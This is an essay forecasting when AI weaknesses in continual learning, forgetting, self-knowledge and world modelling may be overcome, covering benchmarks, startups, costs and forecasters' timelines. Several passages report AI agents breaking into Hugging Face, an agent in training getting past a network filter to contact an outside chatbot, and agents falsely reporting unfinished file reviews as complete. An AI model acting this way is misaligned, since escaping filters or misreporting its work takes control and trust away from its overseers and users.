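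Weak theory of mind has a similar trade-off. Minai argues that people will find it easier to cooperate with AGI agents and correct them if each side can model the other's mind. The same ability could help agents manipulate people. But in Moore and colleagues' experiments, language models were more persuasive than humans even though they were bad at inferring what simpler targets knew and wanted. Poor theory of mind may therefore do little to prevent manipulation, while still causing agents to misunderstand instructions.

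## Judging how soon competition would remove the weaknesses

Any protection these weaknesses offer, and the harm they do in ordinary work, will last only until developers fix them. Someone who signs a five-year contract for an AI system, or writes rules for frozen models, needs some idea of when that will happen.

Most published forecasts give a single date for AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* suggests forecasting the missing abilities one at a time, and guesses that most people would then expect AGI later. They probably would, partly because multiplying the separate chances gives a low total. If AGI needs five abilities, and each independently has an even chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is only 3%. This calculation can make AGI look too distant, because one discovery could supply several of the abilities and the first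 AGI may do without some. Separate forecasts are still more useful for the three weaknesses, because different people want them fixed and the fixes have different costs.

### A procedure for each weakness

A forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Name a measure that testers can repeat on new models.
2. Find its latest value and its trend.
3. Ask who would profit from improving it.
4. List what a remedy costs to deploy, as well as to invent.
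5. State in advance what result would count as removal.

The last step stops people from changing the standard once they see the results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standard of this kind for AGI, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. A system could pass in one long session and remember nothing of it the next day, so this test wouldn't show that lasting learning had arrived. Each weakness needs its own criterion, and these are possible ones:

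| Weakness | Measure | Latest value | Removed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lasting learning | Gain from experience on Continual Learning Bench | 25%, June 2026 | It gains as much as a person doing the same jobs |
| Forgetting | Old answers lost after 100 updates | No public figure for a frontier model | Under 1% |
| Poor self-modelling | Incomplete file reviews that the agent reports as complete | 53%, 2026 | Under 1%, including on unfamiliar work |
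| Weak models of rule-governed worlds | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7%, September 2026 | It matches the average person on new private games |
| Weak models of physical events | IntPhys 2 | Near chance for most models, 2025 | It matches people |
| Weak models of people | Predicting behaviour in SimpleToM | About 84%, 2024 | It does as well as on questions about what people know |

Only ARC-AGI-3 has a clear trend, the steep rise described earlier. Continual Learning Bench and Smyth and colleagues' file-review test have each produced only one round of results. Forecasters therefore know roughly how severe most of these weaknesses are, but not how fast models are overcoming them. Running the same tests on each new generation of models would help more than another opinion survey.

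### How quickly earlier limits fell

In May 2025, a leading model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the set of puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3, and this seemed to show a deep limit. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%.

Odds show the pace of such a change better than percentages. If *p* is the score, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), which rose from about 0.03 to 19, an average increase of about 50% a month. At a constant rate, the score would have reached 10% after three months and 50% after nine, and it would have taken only about a year to go from 10% to 95%. But we can't tell from two scores whether progress was this smooth, and other benchmarks may stall.

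Forgetting looks much more stubborn, since researchers have studied it since 1989. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast for such problems. If nobody has solved a problem in *n* years, the chance of a solution in the next *k* years is

*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/41 chance, or about 7%, of a cure in the next three years after 37 years without one. But this calculation gives every year equal weight. If the next three years bring as much work on the problem as the previous 37 did, the chance is 37/75, or about 49%.

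So the forecast depends on how much new effort goes into reducing forgetting. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* argues that most of the new money goes into scaling language models and image and video generators, and very little into the missing science. But the 37 years of work have produced remedies, the best of which already prevent most forgetting in published tests.

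Competition will probably remove a weakness soon, as with ARC-AGI-2, if a computer can score it easily, because developers can then train models to improve the score. A computer can easily score whether an agent learns a new game or makes false claims about which files it has read. Scoring whether the agent understood what a customer was worried about is much harder.

People have often been too confident about what AI can't do. In 2024, Sublime concluded that because a network's input and output layers are fixed, an AI could not possibly connect to systems it wasn't meant to reach. The layers are still fixed, but that didn't stop agents that OpenAI was testing from breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

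*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1% in November 2025. One of its arguments compares how fast AI and people learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice. But the comparison counts all of AlphaStar's practice and leaves out what a person learns before starting the game. Pre-training gives language models some of that background, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people do.

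The same essay argued that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific, technical or academic field. Less than a year later, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* mentioned in passing that AI proves abstract mathematical conjectures. A stronger argument in the essay comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will remove the weaknesses. But it gives little reason to doubt remedies that change how a model trains, and a forecast below 0.1% would have to rule those out too.

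Optimists have been wrong too. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would take over 90% of coding by September, and it didn't, even at his own company, Anthropic. By February 2026, however, he was saying that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, so he was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

### Who would pay for a cure

Companies have a reason to want systems that learn on the job. Tech.eu cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings. Devotion AI Labs, a company that Tech.eu profiled in December 2026, partly blames models that have to be told repeatedly how an organisation works. Devotion sells a remedy, so it has an interest in that explanation. Large firms are also slow to adopt new tools because lawyers and security staff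 have to approve them first.

Trajectory, a company of 18 people, retrains open models on feedback that a customer's staff give about the models' work. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reports that investors valued the company at $300 million in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's developers compare base models to brilliant graduate students in their first job, and say the economy pays more for thirty years' experience.

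Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models without running their own training hardware. The company says in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that the market for customised models had been small because the training tools were poor, not because customising had little value. If the company is wrong, the most likely explanation is that notes and good instructions are enough for most customers.

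Either company could succeed without solving forgetting, since a law firm, for example, may not care if its contract-reading model gets worse at chemistry. Growing sales of customised models would therefore show that businesses want learning systems, but not that anyone had built a general model that keeps all its skills as it learns.

Oak Lab is working directly on a cure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded it in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*), which is about as much power as a human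 brain uses.

The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* reports that Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data. This rules out replay, the remedy for forgetting with the best record on large models, so Oak Lab has chosen a harder problem than its competitors need to solve.

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains this choice by the two founders' "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. If that's right, no amount of pre-training can replace learning in use. But a search tool and a file of notes also update what a system knows, so the hypothesis doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights.

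### What it would cost to give every user a learning model

If a developer gave each of 1.2 billion users a personal adapter of 1 gigabyte, the adapters would take up 1.2 exabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $24 million a month, or 24 cents per user a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

Training and testing cost far more. If updating each adapter takes one cent of computing a night, the developer pays $12 million a night, or about $4.4 billion a year. A safety check at $1 per adapter would cost $1.2 billion each time the developer ran it on all of them. The developer could test a sample instead, but most users would then have a model that nobody had tested.

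At 100 kilobytes per user, notes would take up 120 terabytes, one ten-thousandth of the space adapters would need. They are also better for privacy, because a user can read, correct or delete a note. A fact that training has spread across an adapter's weights is much harder to find and remove.

A developer could save most of this money by training one shared model on what all its users teach it. That would also make each lesson more valuable, since every copy would have it. But the shared model might reveal one company's secrets to a competitor. Devotion promises its customers not to pool what its models learn, so each customer's model has to learn separately.

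Kevin Li, one of Devotion's founders, argues that most businesses lack the computing power to fine-tune large models, and that repeated fine-tuning gets too expensive when company policies keep changing. Devotion instead trains a small model on how a customer works and uses it to improve the prompts sent to a large frozen model. Only the small model has to keep learning, which makes updates cheaper, but this doesn't improve the large model's own abilities.

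Longer context windows would avoid weight updates. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast in February 2026 that extending them is an engineering problem. The main difficulty is memory, because the system must keep intermediate results for every token it has read. Patel replied that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 but not much since, and that people find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei suggested performance can drop when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a long one.

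Context windows initially doubled six times in three years. If that pace resumed, they would take about two years to grow from 1 million to 15 million tokens, enough for the 500 working days of text mentioned earlier.

### Why a workaround may beat a cure

A developer compares a cure for forgetting with the best workaround. Suppose an assistant that learned like a good employee would be worth $100 more per user each year than one that remembered nothing. Notes, the workaround, provide $70 of that value and cost $2. Weight updates, the cure, provide $95 and cost $30. The developer gains $68 from notes and $65 from updates, so it chooses notes. It would have bought updates if notes didn't exist. Each improvement in note-taking makes updates harder to justify, but if their cost fell to $20, the developer would choose them over the current notes.

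How much notes can help depends on the job. In their February interview, Patel suggested that coding agents improved so fast because the codebase serves as an external memory, which most jobs don't have. Amodei replied that this supports his view, since the model can read the codebase and learn what would take a new employee months. Both may be right, because notes and long contexts work best where people have already written down most of the lessons.

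Li describes a model that can't tell which of five conflicting data sources the finance team trusts, because no database contains the answer. Once somebody tells the model, a one-line note is enough to record it. Patel's video editors are a harder case, because much of what they learn about taste would be difficult to write down.

Competition also affects how much a cure is worth to the developer that finds it. Patel observed that the leading developers overtake one another every few months. A company that expects its rivals to catch up that quickly has less reason to pay for long research and more reason to ship a workaround now. But a customer will be reluctant to replace an assistant that has spent a year learning its business, and a rival can't easily copy what the assistant has learned. Devotion says its clients own their data but it keeps the methods for retraining the models, so a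 client that left would lose the means of updating its model.

Self-knowledge is harder to sell than memory. A user notices at once if an assistant has forgotten yesterday's conversation, but may take weeks to discover that it falsely claimed to have finished a task. An honest agent can also look worse than its rivals. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 missed files about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but reported this far more often, so a buyer who read only the final reports might well prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

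The new companies fit this pattern. Oak Lab, Trajectory, Thinking Machines and Devotion all emphasise learning or customising, and none presents self-knowledge as its main product. Hassabis's public lists of what AGI still lacks include continual learning, memory, reasoning, planning and world models, but not self-knowledge.

Developers have some reason to improve a model's self-knowledge, because an agent that checks its work finishes more jobs. Thinking Machines advertises that its Inkling 2 Small model "verifies its work without being asked". So commercial pressure will probably improve the parts of self-knowledge that raise success rates well before the parts that only make a model's reports about itself more accurate.

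### Faster research and safety pauses

AI may speed up the work of fixing these weaknesses. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made AI development 15% to 20% faster overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. At 20%, three years of work would take two and a half. A problem that would have taken decades would still take much longer than a few years, but he expects the effect to keep growing. Outsiders can't easily check his estimate, and Patel pointed to a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got less done.

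Safety problems have slowed some development. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By 22 November, ARC Prize was listing scores for GPT-6.2, so the pauses don't seem to have delayed new models by more than a few months.

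A pause would be more expensive for a developer whose models learned in use. A developer can keep selling a frozen model while training stops, but pausing a model that learns continually would remove the feature its customers were paying for. Governments might also restrict such learning. In another February 2026 interview, Amodei suggested that not letting AI systems learn continually might be one way to make them safe. He was sceptical that countries would agree on such a limit, but thought the idea wasn't hopeless.

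### What prominent forecasters expect

| Forecaster | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning in one to two years |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | A scenario in which the leading developer updates its model's weights daily from January 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns office work on the job as well as a person |
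| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years until AI learns as well as a person |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI about a decade away |
| Richard Sutton | 2026 | Forgetting is "totally curable" (no date) |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | Today's language models are a dead end (no date) |
| Steven Byrnes | 2024 | Language models will probably stall before AI transforms the world (no date) |

These forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different things. Amodei and Patel both give a date for learning on the job, but Amodei thinks AI can create most of its economic value without it, and Patel doubts that. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a date for AGI and counts the lack of continual learning as one of several problems that will each take time to solve.

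Hassabis's public forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction, although he says his forecast keeps getting "nearer and nearer". In January 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away (2028 to 2030). The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October. The latest range, 2028 or 2029, falls inside the first one. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to give small changes in his dates little weight.

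In April 2026, Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* had already argued that such lists don't fit with a short AGI timeline, since most of the problems on them are decades old. The two fit better if he has seen unpublished progress or expects the remaining problems to fall as quickly as ARC-AGI-2 did, though outsiders can check only the second explanation.

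Sutskever, Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes all think the field needs new ideas. Sutskever's main reason is that today's models generalise much worse than people do. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects AGI to use something closer to the learning algorithm of the human cortex, though he says he isn't very confident. One reply is that language models might become just capable enough to invent a better architecture. A clumsy system that kept retraining versions of itself for new tasks could perhaps do this within a year or two. All three weaknesses might then be present in the first AGI but not in its successor.

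New scores on Continual Learning Bench would help settle the disagreement about learning. If frozen models with notes or long contexts went from 25% to 70% within a year, Amodei's view would look much stronger. If they stayed near 25% while becoming far better at everything else, Patel and Sutskever would have the better case.

### A forecast for each weakness

Competition has already removed much of the weakness in modelling rule-governed worlds. It remains unclear whether results on ARC-AGI-3 carry over to messier software and office work, but developers have strong commercial reasons to make sure they do.

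Lasting learning will probably arrive in stages. Businesses can already pay to have a model retrained on their own work. By the end of 2028, at least one leading developer will more likely than not sell a frontier model that regularly updates its weights from use. The remedies exist, several well-funded companies want them, and Amodei says Anthropic is working on the problem. Separate weights for every ordinary user will probably take longer because notes cost much less to store and test. Once one developer succeeds, the others could follow within months if the leaders keep overtaking one another as they have so far.

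If buyers ask for accurate reports, agents' false claims of finished work could become much rarer within a model generation or two, because software can check an agent's report against its log. General self-knowledge has no agreed measure and few customers pay for it, so the first AGI could easily still lack it.

Forecasts of when models will get better at predicting physical events and understanding people are the least certain. Robotics companies will pay for better physical prediction, but there is no published trend to extrapolate. Understanding people is valuable in almost every job, but companies can often measure only whether the customer was satisfied or bought something. A model can learn to satisfy customers and sell to them without understanding them any better.
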